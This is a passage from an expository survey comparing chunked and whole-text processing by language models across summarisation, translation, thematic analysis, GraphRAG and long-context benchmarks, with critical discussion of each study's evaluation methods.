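Human readers agreed with 78.2% of GPT-4's markings, about as often as they agreed with each other's. For the summaries in the human study, the readers' markings gave overall scores of 82.1 for incremental updating and 89.4 for hierarchical merging, close to the 82.4 and 90.8 from GPT-4's markings. The mix of errors differed somewhat, with GPT-4 marking more omissions and fewer duplications and language errors than people did.

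With the automatic score, Chang and colleagues could compare more models and chunk sizes, this time with a limit of 900 tokens per summary:

| Model | Chunk size (tokens) | Hierarchical merging | Incremental updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 88,000 | 90.3 | 90.9 |
| Claude 2 | 2,048 | 91.1 | 78.6 |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 89.1 | 82.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 84.2 | 67.0 |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 81.5 | 64.5 |
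| Llama 2 7B | 2,048 | 72.4 | failed |

Llama 2 could not do incremental updating. It copied text from the chunks until it reached the length limit, then did not follow the instruction to compress.

### Why fewer revisions help

When chunks were small, every model scored 7 to 17 points lower with incremental updating than with merging. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the updating instructions. At each update, the model has to decide what to add from the new chunk, what to cut from the old summary, and whether to reorganise the summary. Merging only requires it to combine several finished summaries.

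Repeated editing can also make a coherent summary incoherent. Suppose the third sentence of the running summary introduces Marta as the notary's daughter, and the ninth describes her burning the ledger. An update adds a shipwreck, which pushes the summary over its length limit, and the compression call cuts the third sentence as a minor detail. The ninth sentence now mentions Marta without the reader knowing who she is.

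At 2,048 tokens per chunk, a book of average length needs 92 updates after the first summary, and any of them can damage the summary in this way. At 88,000 tokens per chunk, it needs only two. Claude 2's score for incremental updating rose accordingly, from 78.6 to 90.9.

Larger chunks mean fewer boundaries as well as fewer revisions. But hierarchical merging also had far fewer boundaries at 88,000 tokens, and its score did not improve, going from 91.1 to 90.3. This suggests that the constant revising harmed coherence more than the splitting did, at least for Claude 2, the only model tested at both sizes.

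### More detail or a better structure?

The same four proofreaders also compared pairs of GPT-4 summaries of the same book, without knowing which procedure had produced which. These are the percentages who preferred each version:

| Question | Incremental updating | Hierarchical merging |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | 83% | 11% |
| Structure | 35% | 59% |
| Logical consistency | 38% | 53% |
| Overall | 44% | 54% |

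The overall result, 54 to 44 across 100 pairs, is close to even and could easily have arisen by chance, whereas a split of 83 to 11 could not. Some readers accepted a confusing summary because it contained more information, and their preferences did not track BooookScore. Someone who wants to recall a book they have read may reasonably choose the incremental version, since they already know characters such as Marta.

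### A perfect score for a poor summary

Neither the proofreaders nor GPT-4 had access to the books when they marked errors. That made the study affordable, but it also means that a summary can drop an entire subplot and still score 100% if the remaining sentences make sense. Deleting the three faulty sentences from the 20-sentence example would tell the reader less, yet it would raise the score from 85% to 100% if the other 17 still made sense.

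Summaries of *A History of Burning*, a novel about several generations of an Indian family in Uganda, had some flaws that a coherence score can miss. With chunks of 88,000 tokens, Claude 2 left out the entire story of the first generation, yet that setup has one of the highest average scores in the study. GPT-4 padded its summaries with vague remarks about the characters' resilience and determination. These are hard to mark as confusing because they contain so little information. The summaries also got one character's parentage wrong, which can lower the score only if the summary contradicts itself.

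All errors also count equally, so a clumsy preposition lowers the score as much as leaving out the motive for a murder. The eight types come only from GPT-4's errors, so other models may fail in ways the list does not cover.

All the models in the table date from 2023. Later work has used the two summarising procedures more often than the score. Miyazato and colleagues followed Chang and colleagues' versions of both procedures but judged the results by question answering. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) focused on faithfulness, and used the hierarchical version with Llama 3.1 8B to try to reduce unsupported claims. The 12-point gap between Claude 2's two incremental scores is therefore a poor guide to how a 2026 model would perform. A newer model may well update a summary without disrupting the surrounding text.

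### Translation: joining chunks without compressing them

Translation separates the effects of splitting from those of compression. A translation should keep every sentence, so Marta's introduction stays in the text. The program joins the translated chunks in order, so the remaining problem is whether they agree with each other.

*Unlocking Latent Discourse Translation in LLMs Through Quality-Aware Decoding* (2025) lists four things that must stay consistent in a translation: repeated names and terms, the gender of pronouns, the level of formality, and verb forms. Suppose two characters in an English novel become lovers in chunk 50, and the French translation switches from the formal *vous* to the intimate *tu*. English uses "you" for both, so a model call that receives only chunk 51 may go back to *vous*.

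Giving the model the full text is harder in translation than in summarisation, because the output is about as long as the input. A translation of the example book would exceed the output limits of GPT-6 Astra and the current Claude models, so a translator has to divide the work.

### Names and terms

*Index-Translate* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter model trained to translate documents of up to about 64,000 tokens in one call. The paper compares it with chunked translation by the same model and by Qwen3.8 Flash. Each chunked call had a lot of help from a glossary, the neighbouring source text and the end of the previous translation.

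One document was a Chinese web novel with a character whose name, Wang Fei, is also the word for a royal consort. The table shows how each version referred to this character about a third of the way through, just past the middle, and near the end:

| Version | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document, 9B model | Mentor Wang Fei | Wang Fei | Wang Fei |
| Chunks, 9B model, automatic glossary | Instructor Wangfei | the Dean | The Queen Consort |
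| Chunks, Flash, automatic glossary | Princess Consort | the Princess Consort | Princess Consort |
| Chunks, Flash, glossary from the full text | Instructor Wang Fei | Wang Fei | Wang Fei |

A reader of the second version would probably take this character for three people. A glossary drawn from the full text gave consistent results here, but did not always help. For an English book, Flash wrote the scholar Zeitlin's name two different ways in Chinese, even with such a glossary.

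The third example is less convincing. A history of glaciation defines an ice age as a long cold episode that contains both colder stages, called glacials, and warmer ones. The 9B model kept "ice age" and "glacial" apart when it translated the whole document, while Flash used one Chinese word for both when it worked in chunks. Li and colleagues treat this as a weakness of chunking. But the two definitions are close together in the source, and the 9B model also kept the terms apart when it worked in chunks. The cause may simply be poor word choice in Flash's translation, and the comparison includes no whole-document translation by Flash to test this.

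The developers of the whole-document model selected these passages from three documents. The passages show that such errors occur, but not how often. The 9B model may also have been at a disadvantage with short passages because it was trained on long ones.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Doc2FRC*, training models with about 7 billion parameters to translate whole documents or chunks of 256 to 512 tokens. They measured consistency by taking each recurring word in a human translation and checking what the model had written in its place. If the human translator used "treaty" five times and the model used one word four times and another word once, the consistency for "treaty" is 80%. The overall score is the average across all recurring words, with more weight on frequent ones.

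Translation models trained with the full document as context had the most consistent terminology. Those trained on separate chunks, with at most two preceding chunks for context, were less consistent but often produced better translations overall, partly because models tended to get stuck repeating text when translating whole documents. On TED talk transcripts, one model had a repetition rate of 13.6% when it translated whole documents and 1.1% when it worked in chunks.

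Adding a single preceding chunk did little for consistency. The score rose from 89.9% to 90.6% for talks translated into English but fell from 80.8% to 79.8% for Chinese web novels. One would expect this if the earlier uses of a term are often much further back. The score also doesn't measure accuracy, so a model that mistranslates "treaty" the same way five times gets full marks.

### Pronouns

*Source-primed Multi-turn Conversation Helps Large Language Models Translate Documents* (Hu, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2025) tests a compromise in which the model reads the whole source before translating it one paragraph at a time. The paper compares this with translating each paragraph separately and with a running conversation that contains only the earlier paragraphs and their translations.

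For Chinese to English, they used a measure called BlonDE, which checks pronouns, names, tense and connecting words. Llama 3.1 8B scored as follows:

| What the model had in each call | No worked examples | Three worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | 33.7 | 36.6 |
| Earlier paragraphs and their translations | 34.4 | 38.0 |
| The whole source, plus earlier translations | 37.9 | 38.8 |

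Reading the whole source first gave the best results, but its lead over translating paragraphs separately shrank from 4.2 points to 2.1 when the prompt included three worked examples. Those examples came from outside the document, so they could not have helped identify whom a pronoun such as "she" referred to. Some of the improvement must therefore reflect generally better translation rather than the use of distant context. The published scores also combine pronouns with the other features.

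There is more direct evidence that pronouns are a separate problem. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that Mohammed and Niculae altered the surrounding text they gave to nine language models and two older translation models. Gains in overall document translation quality did not carry over to pronouns.

A few paragraphs of extra context may not be enough to translate a pronoun correctly, as a case in *Discourse Dependency* (2026) shows. In a novel translated into Korean, "they" refers to Ivory, a non-binary character. Every automatic method in the comparison made it plural, while the human editor used Ivory's name, drawing on information from much earlier in the story. The automatic versions also spelled another character's name, Aquilo, in three ways.

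### How much does it matter with better models?

The answer seems to depend on the model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Loong*, had GPT-4.1 rate translations for general quality, cohesion, coherence, and consistency of style and terminology. For news translated into English, these were the average ratings out of 100:

| What the model had in each call | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
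| Five sentences alone | 79.6 | 89.1 |
| Five sentences and the full translation history | 74.3 | 90.0 |
| Five sentences and selected notes on earlier text | 87.6 | 90.4 |

The smaller model did worse with the full history than with no history, but much better with notes. The larger model's scores for the three arrangements were within 1.3 points of each other. These results are for news articles averaging under 1,000 words, which are an easy test. On web novels, Llama 3.1 8B's rating rose from 53.3 with isolated segments to 60.8 with the full history and 63.0 with notes.

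Whole-document translation also gets worse with length. In Li and colleagues' test on Chinese web novels, Qwen3.8 Flash's quality score fell from 0.80 at 4,000 tokens to 0.49 at 64,000, and it left some sentences unfinished and others in Chinese. Their specially trained 9B model fell only from 0.78 to 0.74, but they had used the same test passages while developing it, which may have inflated its scores. They did not score chunked translation on this test. In *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* (2025), one model given 4,000 tokens to translate wrote a summary instead.

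In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches with stronger models while choosing a translation system for a larger study. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each translated the openings of 16 novels into English, once in a single call and once in separate chunks of about 1,000 tokens. Each opening was about 8,000 words long in the published translation. With both methods, the model then revised its full draft with the whole source text available. A fifth version came from a more elaborate system, in which AI agents translated and reviewed chunks before checking the full draft.

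Raters read all five versions of a book without knowing which was which and picked a favourite:

| Version | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| One call, then revision | 1 | 4 |
| Separate chunks, then revision | 3 | 3 |

The agents' version won the other five votes. Chunking did not put either model at an obvious disadvantage, perhaps because the revision repaired inconsistencies between chunks. But 16 votes is a very small sample, and five of the six raters were study authors. The raters also had to read only 2,000 words, which is long enough to include a chunk boundary but too short to reveal inconsistencies between distant chunks, such as a name that changes twenty chapters later.

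## Do themes that run through a whole document survive splitting?

Themes are harder to keep consistent than names or pronouns, which a translator can check against the source. A theme is an interpretation, and people may express the same one in entirely different words.

Qualitative researchers usually build themes from codes. *Position* (Yi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines a code as a concise label for a feature of the text relevant to the research question, and a theme as a broader pattern that emerges from grouping related codes. In interviews with nurses, the codes "works through lunch", "covers for absent colleagues" and "takes paperwork home" might form a theme of unpaid work.

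Many analysts follow six phases set out by the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke. They read the material repeatedly, code it, group the codes into candidate themes, check the themes against the data, define and name them, and write the report. Because they read the material repeatedly before coding it, they already know what is on page 30 when they code page 3.

### Local and distributed themes

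Suppose a nurse called Ruth talks about new software that ranks patients by urgency, and the transcript is split into nine chunks. In chunk 1, she says she ignored the ranking for weeks and did her rounds as usual. In chunk 5, she compares the ranking with her own judgement and finds they usually agree. In chunk 9, she describes a day when the software was down and she stood at the desk not knowing whom to see first. She complains about short staffing in all three chunks.

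Short staffing is a *local* theme, because any one of these chunks shows it. Independent calls will probably find it several times. Ruth's growing dependence on the software is a *distributed* theme, which appears only when the passages are read together. The three calls might produce the codes "scepticism about software", "software agrees with staff" and "disruption from outages". Each code is accurate, but the last makes a loss of confidence look like a technical fault.

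A merging call could still connect the codes if they came with quotations, the speaker's name and their order in the interview. The model is more likely to connect them with incremental updating, provided the running notes still include Ruth's early refusal when it reaches chunk 9.

A distributed theme can also be a contradiction or a silence. Ruth might praise her manager in chunk 2 and describe hiding a mistake from her in chunk 7, or she might talk about patient safety for an hour without mentioning the doctors. One chunk isn't enough to show that silence, because every chunk leaves out most topics.

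The formal account behind the interview study by Adeseye and colleagues excludes such themes by definition. It counts a concept as valid if at least one chunk contains sufficient evidence for it:

Support(concept) = 1 if some chunk supports the concept, and 0 otherwise

The interview as a whole supports the theme of Ruth's growing dependence well, but no single chunk does, so the theme's value is 0. The formal omission rate counts only valid concepts, so a system that never finds themes spread across chunks can still have an omission rate of zero.

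The experiment itself was less restrictive, because the researchers who wrote its answer key could have included distributed themes. But Ruth's theme would be hard to preserve through the evidence check, since no single quotation supports it, and through a merge that groups similar claims.

One could fix the definition by letting a set of chunks count as evidence, but there are many more sets than chunks. Nine chunks form 36 pairs and 84 groups of three, so checking them all would take 120 calls instead of nine.

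### What can go wrong when themes are merged

Local themes can survive the first step and still be damaged when the results are combined. Suppose 30 nurses give interviews like Ruth's, and a model codes each chunk separately.

Separate calls will return the same theme under different names, such as "understaffing", "too few nurses at night" and "unsafe workload". Unless these names are merged, a problem that 20 nurses mention looks like three smaller ones. *What Limits Us?* (2026), a study of the limitations that language-technology researchers report in their own papers, uses a separate merging prompt because codes from independent batches are often synonyms.

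Different themes can also share a name. "Poor communication" might mean doctors who don't listen in one interview and shift changes announced too late in another. The pipeline in *Automated Thematic Analysis for Clinical Qualitative Data* (2026) removes duplicate codes by name and adds up how often they occurred. That would turn these two complaints into one code with an inflated count. The merging prompt in *What Limits Us?* instead instructs the model to read the evidence behind each code before merging any.

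Merging can also obscure or remove rare themes. If two of the 30 nurses say they are afraid to report errors, this may end up under "stress", where it is hard to notice among complaints about workload, or be dropped. Some systems drop rare material on purpose. The same prompt in *What Limits Us?* includes an instruction to filter out weak or idiosyncratic codes as noise, and *ReTAG* (2025), a system for answering questions about large collections, keeps only topics that occur several times.

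Adeseye and colleagues likewise require every merged theme to have support from a minimum number of documents. If that minimum is two or more, the method must discard some concepts that are valid under its own definition. A frequency rule removes some of the model's inventions, because they are less likely to recur. But rare themes can also be important. For example, two nurses who hide errors may matter more to a hospital than 20 who dislike the rota. Khalid and Witmer (2025) reviewed 12 studies in *Prompt Engineering for Large Language Model-assisted Inductive Thematic Analysis*, and eight of those studies raised concerns about deeper interpretation, such as grasping context or recognising the importance of less frequent data.

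Finally, labels tend to become generic, because the name of a merged group has to fit everything in it. "Understaffing", "late shift changes" and "fear of reporting errors" all fit under "workplace challenges", but that label is too broad to be useful to the hospital. Each further round of merging can make the label vaguer.

How far to merge depends on the research question. The prompt in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) merges codes for opposing positions on the same risk, because the study records each paper's stance separately so that the stances can be compared. Merging Ruth's scepticism with her later reliance would be harmless if the system also recorded her stance and when in the interview she expressed it, but without that record only the code "attitudes to software" would remain.

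### Merging by similarity

A common way to merge codes is to turn each into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A program then calculates the cosine of the angle between each pair of embeddings. This cosine similarity is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. The program links every pair whose similarity is above a chosen threshold and treats the linked codes as one theme.

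Links can form chains. As a made-up example, take a threshold of 0.7 and three codes:

- "software tracks every break" and "breaks are too short" have a similarity of 0.75.
- "breaks are too short" and "too few staff to cover breaks" have a similarity of 0.8.
- "software tracks every break" and "too few staff to cover breaks" have a similarity of only 0.4.

If the program groups everything that is connected, surveillance and understaffing become one theme. Raising the similarity threshold to 0.78 separates them, but it may also split "understaffing" from "too few nurses at night". The program may also group opposites such as "trusts the ranking" and "does not trust the ranking", because embeddings often place phrases with nearly the same words and subject close together.

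Similarity is also the wrong test for a theme spread across a document. Ruth's refusal and her later helplessness belong together because one developed into the other, even though their labels may not be similar.

### Merging through a shared codebook

The alternative is to give every call the same codebook, a list of codes with definitions. Two calls are then more likely to use the same name for the same thing, and nobody has to match hundreds of labels afterwards.

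But someone has to write the codebook first, and if it comes from the first few interviews, later material may end up in codes that don't quite fit, which brings back early-segment dominance. *LOGOS* (2025) tries to avoid this by revising its codes in rounds. For each passage, the program collects up to 200 candidate codes with a similarity of at least 0.6 to those already assigned. The model then chooses at most 20 and can add new ones. But its instructions favour reuse, and a suitable code that doesn't resemble those already assigned may never become a candidate.

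Models also apply codebooks unevenly. *When LLMs fall short in Deductive Coding* (2025) tested models on medical dialogues and found that their agreement with human coders on several rare codes was no better than chance. The models also confused codes with similar meanings, such as direct and indirect requests. Agreement was still modest with a second codebook whose codes were clearly distinct, so similarity in meaning was only part of the problem. A shared codebook can therefore make theme names consistent across chunks while what counts as each theme still varies.

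### Nine focus groups about a heart condition

In *LLM-TA*, Raza, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared a chunked thematic analysis of nine focus groups with a human team's analysis. The participants were 42 parents of children with a rare heart defect, and the transcripts had a median length of 11,457 words. Three researchers had coded the transcripts independently and agreed on 12 themes, which took about 30 person-hours.

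Raza and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini chunks of up to 1,500 words, and it wrote about one code, with quotations, for every 225 words. A program then divided the codes into groups in their original order. The model formed preliminary themes for each group and merged these into a final list. The researchers tried this without an example, with an example from a related study, and with the example plus Reflexion, in which the model criticises its own draft and revises it. For comparison, they ran Mathis and colleagues' method, which does not use chunks, with and without Reflexion.

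The *hit rate* is the share of human themes that resemble at least one of the model's themes. The paper also reports a "Jaccard similarity", which here means the share of all possible pairs of human and model themes that count as similar. Three embedding models and a language model each classified the pairs as similar or not.

| Method | Hit rate, embeddings | Hit rate, judge | Similar pairs, embeddings | Similar pairs, judge |
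|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathis and colleagues' method | 0.500–0.750 | 0.667 | 0.097–0.146 | 0.056 |
| Same, with Reflexion | 0.417–0.583 | 0.750 | 0.083–0.139 | 0.042 |
| LLM-TA, no example | 0.917–1.000 | 0.750 | 0.389–0.410 | 0.118 |
| LLM-TA, one example | 0.917–1.000 | 0.917 | 0.285–0.396 | 0.174 |
| LLM-TA, one example and Reflexion | 0.833–1.000 | 0.917 | 0.215–0.291 | 0.152 |
| Human themes compared with themselves | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.486–0.583 | 0.104 |

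The last row shows that the high embedding scores come from a lenient measure. Twelve completely distinct themes compared with themselves would give 12 matches in 144 pairs, or 0.083. The human themes score about 0.5, so many of the team's separate themes have embeddings similar enough to count as matches, which makes a hit easy to get.

The judge was much stricter. By its count, LLM-TA without an example found nine of the 12 human themes, the same as the better version of the older method. The versions with an example found 11. The judge's scores also suggest that the model's themes were broad. With one example, each model theme matched about two human themes on average (0.174 × 12 = 2.1), while each human theme matched an average of only 1.25 human themes, including itself.

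A high share of similar pairs is therefore not clearly a good result, though the paper treats it as one. A vague theme such as "worries about my child's heart" could match most of the human themes and raise both scores. Yi and colleagues, including three members of the LLM-TA team, later proposed a measure that would prevent this by matching each model theme with at most one human theme.

Raza and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to chunking, but they also gave their pipeline more detailed prompts and ran it at a different randomness setting from the older method. They did not test their pipeline on whole transcripts, so the effect of chunking alone is unknown. Chunking may well have helped, because in early experiments on Danish family interviews for *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026), output was less stable when segments were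 longer.

One of the original human analysts also assessed the themes and found the version without an example more useful than the one with it, despite its lower hit rate. The analyst still criticised several themes. "Finding relief in a diagnosis after health crises" fitted a few families whose child had suffered a cardiac arrest, but most parents whose child's condition was found by chance had become more anxious. A theme about money gave too much weight to a subject that rarely came up. Another combined doctors' empathy with the clarity of their explanations, which the analyst considered separate issues.

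So merging does not always favour frequent themes. A cardiac arrest is probably the most striking event in its chunk, and nothing in that chunk shows that few other families had the same experience. Counting sources during the merge could have shown this, but the prompt asked for overarching themes. The study doesn't show whether a model given the whole transcripts would have produced the same error.

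### Thirty-one interviews in four batches

Markelius, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations*, used a newer model and split the text only for coding. They had interviewed 31 disabled university students about getting support from a robot or a smart speaker. Claude Sonnet 4.6 coded the interviews in four batches, because the researchers expected its output to deteriorate with too much text at once. They then pooled all the codes in one codebook, from which Claude formed and refined the themes. A researcher with expertise in disability had analysed the same interviews by hand.

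Both analyses ended with five themes, but they divided the material differently:

| Human themes | Claude's themes |
|---|---|
| Fluency of interaction | Comparing interaction modes |
| Effort requirements | Experiencing psychological safety and reduced social burden |
| Sensitivity to disability needs | Navigating the robot's embodied presence |
| Power dynamics | Negotiating risks, limitations, and social concerns |
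| Social attributes | Recognising practical value for disability navigation and advocacy |

(The table lists each set separately, so themes in the same row are not matches.)

The researchers measured agreement with adjusted mutual information, which compares how utterances are grouped, regardless of what the themes are called. A score of 1 means identical groupings, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Themes scored 0.231 and subthemes 0.225. Both scores were well above those from random shuffling, but far from close agreement.

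Some themes matched fairly well. For instance, many utterances about effort went into Claude's theme about psychological safety and social burden. But utterances about power dynamics were spread almost evenly over three of Claude's themes. This would be expected if recognising a theme about who is in control depends on connecting remarks about different subjects. The theme might also be harder to recognise in any single remark, and the study did not have Claude code all the interviews together for comparison. It also had no second human analyst, so 0.231 could partly reflect ordinary differences in interpretation.

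A program that merges codes by similarity can also miss the loss of an important term. One student worried that robots might have unintended sexist, racist or ableist views. The human code was "Concern over ableism and other biases", and Claude's was "Concern about AI bias and discrimination". Their similarity of 0.639 was the highest in the study, but Claude's code omitted ableism, the term most relevant to a study of disabled students. The lowest similarity, 0.042, was between "Breaks it down" and "Robot's encouraging tone soothes anxiety", although both codes describe the same remark, in which a student made both points.

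Good codes may not lead to good themes. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*, Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues (2025) had models build themes for each of 15 interviews with software engineers and then across the whole set. Four experts, who did not know which codes came from people, preferred the models' codes 61% of the time. But the experts found that the models fragmented the data unnecessarily, missed implied meanings and sometimes produced themes with unclear boundaries.

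### GraphRAG: grouping by connection instead of position

GraphRAG, a method from Microsoft, is the best-known attempt to answer questions about the themes of a large collection. *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for questions such as "What are the main themes in the dataset?" Ordinary retrieval handles these questions badly because no single passage contains the answer.

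A model reads each chunk and lists the important people, places and organisations in it and how they are related. The program combines these lists into a graph, in which each entity is a point and each relationship is a line. An algorithm divides the graph into communities of closely connected entities, then divides those into smaller communities. The model then writes a summary of each community.

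When a user asks a question, the program shuffles the community summaries and divides them among several calls. Each call produces a partial answer and scores its helpfulness from 0 to 100. The program discards answers that score 0, ranks the rest by score, and passes as many of the top answers as fit to a final call.

This could help with distributed themes, because one summary can combine material from distant chunks. If the model recorded Ruth's relationship with the software in chunks 1, 5 and 9, all three descriptions would be attached to the same line in the graph. But the model then condenses these descriptions, and unless they include dates or stages, the condensed version could be only that Ruth uses the software. The method also depends on what the model extracted. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) found that in a simpler graph-based system, only about 66% of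 the entities needed for answers were in the graph.

Edge and colleagues tested GraphRAG on two collections, podcast transcripts totaling about a million tokens and news articles totaling about 1.7 million. They compared it with retrieval and with plain map-reduce, which also produced partial answers and then a final one, but worked directly from the source text. GPT-4 generated 125 questions about broad topics for each collection, and a model judged the answers in pairs.

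GraphRAG clearly beat retrieval on comprehensiveness, winning 72% to 83% of comparisons. Its lead over plain map-reduce was much smaller. It won 57% of comprehensiveness comparisons for the podcasts, using medium-level summaries, and 64% for the news, using more detailed ones. Its broadest summaries had no such advantage over map-reduce.

A second test counted the distinct factual claims in each answer:

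| Method | Claims per answer, podcasts | Claims per answer, news |
|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, four levels of detail | 32.2–32.5 | 31.6–34.2 |
| Plain map-reduce | 31.4 | 32.9 |
| Retrieval | 26.5 | 25.2 |

There were no statistically significant differences between GraphRAG and map-reduce, including in how varied their claims were. The graph's clearest advantage was that, once it was built, the model could answer from the broadest summaries using over 97% fewer context tokens per question than if it went through the source text again. This helps someone with many questions about one collection, but for a single question the model still has to read everything to build the graph.

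Later studies have mainly questioned the comparison with retrieval. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, had GPT-4o mini compare two sets of answers from the same graph-based system, LightRAG. The longer answers, which were always shown first, won 90% of the time. After correcting for order, length and chance, they found that the gains of graph-based systems shrank or disappeared, though GraphRAG stayed slightly ahead of plain retrieval. Their questions were about particular entities and connections in textbooks, so the study doesn't directly test whether GraphRAG is good at finding themes.

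Han and colleagues found that the version of GraphRAG meant for broad questions produced more diverse but less comprehensive summaries than retrieval. The finding on comprehensiveness contradicts the original result. Here too, most questions concerned specific people or events. Reversing the order of the answers changed many of the judge's decisions, though GPT-5.4 was less affected than GPT-4o. Neither group repeated the comparison with plain map-reduce.

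Microsoft's *BenchmarkQED* reports a later test on 1,397 health news articles, which balanced the order in which the judge saw the answers. A newer version, LazyGraphRAG, beat the original on both broad and narrow questions. It also beat retrieval with a million-token window, which could hold most of the collection. The judge again compared answers with each other, without a list of themes known to be in the articles, so a system could win while missing an important theme.

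## When does reading the whole text beat splitting it?

Splitting a text cuts some of the connections between its parts, but a model that reads the whole text in one call may use it poorly. Reading the whole text is better when splitting hurts the results more than the long input does. The harm from long inputs is easier to measure, because researchers only have to give a model longer and longer texts and see how its scores change.

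### Counting across a long text

In older tests, the model had to find one sentence hidden in a long text. Most models now do this almost perfectly, but a summary or a thematic analysis draws on much more than one sentence. *OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests whether models can combine facts from all over the text.

The synthetic half of the test joins short items, such as text messages, news headlines or app reviews, into one long input and gives each item a date and a user ID. The questions are about the whole collection, such as how many messages are spam, how users compare, or whether spam became more common after a certain date. The input doesn't include labels, so the model has to classify the items itself and then combine the results. Each item is easy to classify, because Bertsch and colleagues removed any that two weaker models both got wrong.

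The other half uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which a group plays Dungeons & Dragons for four or five hours per episode. Fans have recorded the dice rolls and spells by hand, and the model has to answer questions about them from the transcripts.

These are the scores on the synthetic half when models read everything in one call:

| Model | 8K tokens | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
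| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 70.6 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 84.5 | 76.1 | 61.2 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 62.8 | 55.7 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 54.0 | 47.3 | 35.3 | 23.1 |

GPT-5's synthetic score fell by almost half between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, and its transcript score fell from 58.7 at 55,000 tokens to 36.5 at 175,000. But if we treat the synthetic scores as fidelities, its log-loss less than doubled each time the text doubled in length. Xu and colleagues' theory of the crossover assumes faster growth.

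Some of the decline comes from questions the models left unanswered. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions and refused the rest as impossible or impractical. When it did answer, it was right more often than GPT-5 (52.8% against 44.5%). Gemini 3 Pro returned no answer in 45% of cases at that length because it used up its output limit on reasoning. Misclassified items explain little of the decline. When Bertsch and colleagues put the correct label next to each item, scores rose by only 1 to 11 points, so the models mainly had trouble finding the relevant items and adding them up.

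The scoring also exaggerates the effect of length. A numerical answer scores 0.75 raised to the power of the error, so an answer that is off by one scores 0.75 and one that is off by two scores 0.56. An input of 8,000 tokens holds roughly 130 text messages, and one of 128,000 tokens holds roughly 2,100. A model whose count is off by 1% of the messages in both cases scores about 0.75 on the short input and almost zero on the long one.

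Splitting should work very well on the synthetic half. Bertsch and colleagues acknowledge that a program could have a model label each message separately and then count the labels with ordinary code. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that methods that let a model organise its own work have also beaten whole-text reading on this half.

The transcripts are harder to divide, because players return to earlier events and sometimes revise them. A retrieval system built on GPT-5, which could search the transcripts in up to five steps, scored 16 to 18 points below GPT-5 reading them whole. But that system read only what its searches returned, so we can't tell from this result how well a procedure that processes every chunk would do.

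### Is it the length or the task?

OOLONG's longer inputs contain more items to count, so length and difficulty rise together. *Context Rot*, by Hong, Troynikov and Huber, kept the task the same and added only irrelevant text. All three work for Chroma, which sells retrieval software and so benefits if long prompts look unreliable. However, they published their code, and their basic finding agrees with other studies.

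"Context Rot" tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by hiding a sentence in essays or research papers and asking a question about it. Performance fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the question was less similar in meaning to the hidden sentence. Performance was also worse when the text contained similar but wrong answers, such as writing advice from a professor when the question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate. The position of the hidden sentence made no notable difference, unlike in the studies of position bias.

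Near misses are common in real documents. The example novel might contain a dozen genuine letters besides the forged one, and a model reading the whole book has to distinguish between them, while a single chunk might contain only one letter.

Hong and colleagues also asked models 306 questions about chat histories, giving them either the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. In one answer based on the full history, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that the dates it needed were missing, although they were there. This comparison overstates how well retrieval works, because the short versions came from annotations of which parts were relevant. A real retrieval system has to find those parts itself and will sometimes miss them.

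*Too Long, Didn't Model* (Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from early 2025 on 40 novels. Each model summarised the novels once from the full text and once chapter by chapter, and the study measured how similar the two summaries were. GPT-4.1's similarity scores stayed between 0.80 and 0.82 at every novel length. DeepSeek V3's fell from 0.75 for novels under 32,000 tokens to 0.30 for those over 128,000, barely above the 0.24 for random pairs.

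The models also had to give every character's last known location, and even GPT-4.1 scored only 0.09 at this on the longest novels. But the study has no answer key, so a low score only shows that the whole-novel and chapter-by-chapter outputs disagree. DeepSeek's whole-novel summaries probably did deteriorate as the novels got longer, since a chapter is no harder to summarise in a longer book. With locations, the chapter-by-chapter output could easily be the wrong one, because a model that sees only the chapter in which Marta "went back there" can't tell where she went.

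### What newer models have changed

Looking up information in a long text is close to solved. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes RULER, a standard test of long inputs, as largely saturated for the best models, but not OOLONG. In *LongHarness Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64% on OOLONG's synthetic questions at 128,000 tokens. This is well above GPT-5's 46.4%, but GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on only 50 questions.

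Some models now lose very little accuracy when they read the whole text. *You don't need long context* (2026) compared full inputs with selective reading on LongBench v2, a set of questions about long documents. In selective reading, the model read only the parts it needed and could hold at most 16,000 tokens at a time. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 65% with full inputs and 84% with selective reading, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82% and 83%. These figures are rough, as *LongHarness Bench* reports only 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol with full inputs on the same benchmark, using 50 questions about documents of 90,000 to 128,000 tokens.

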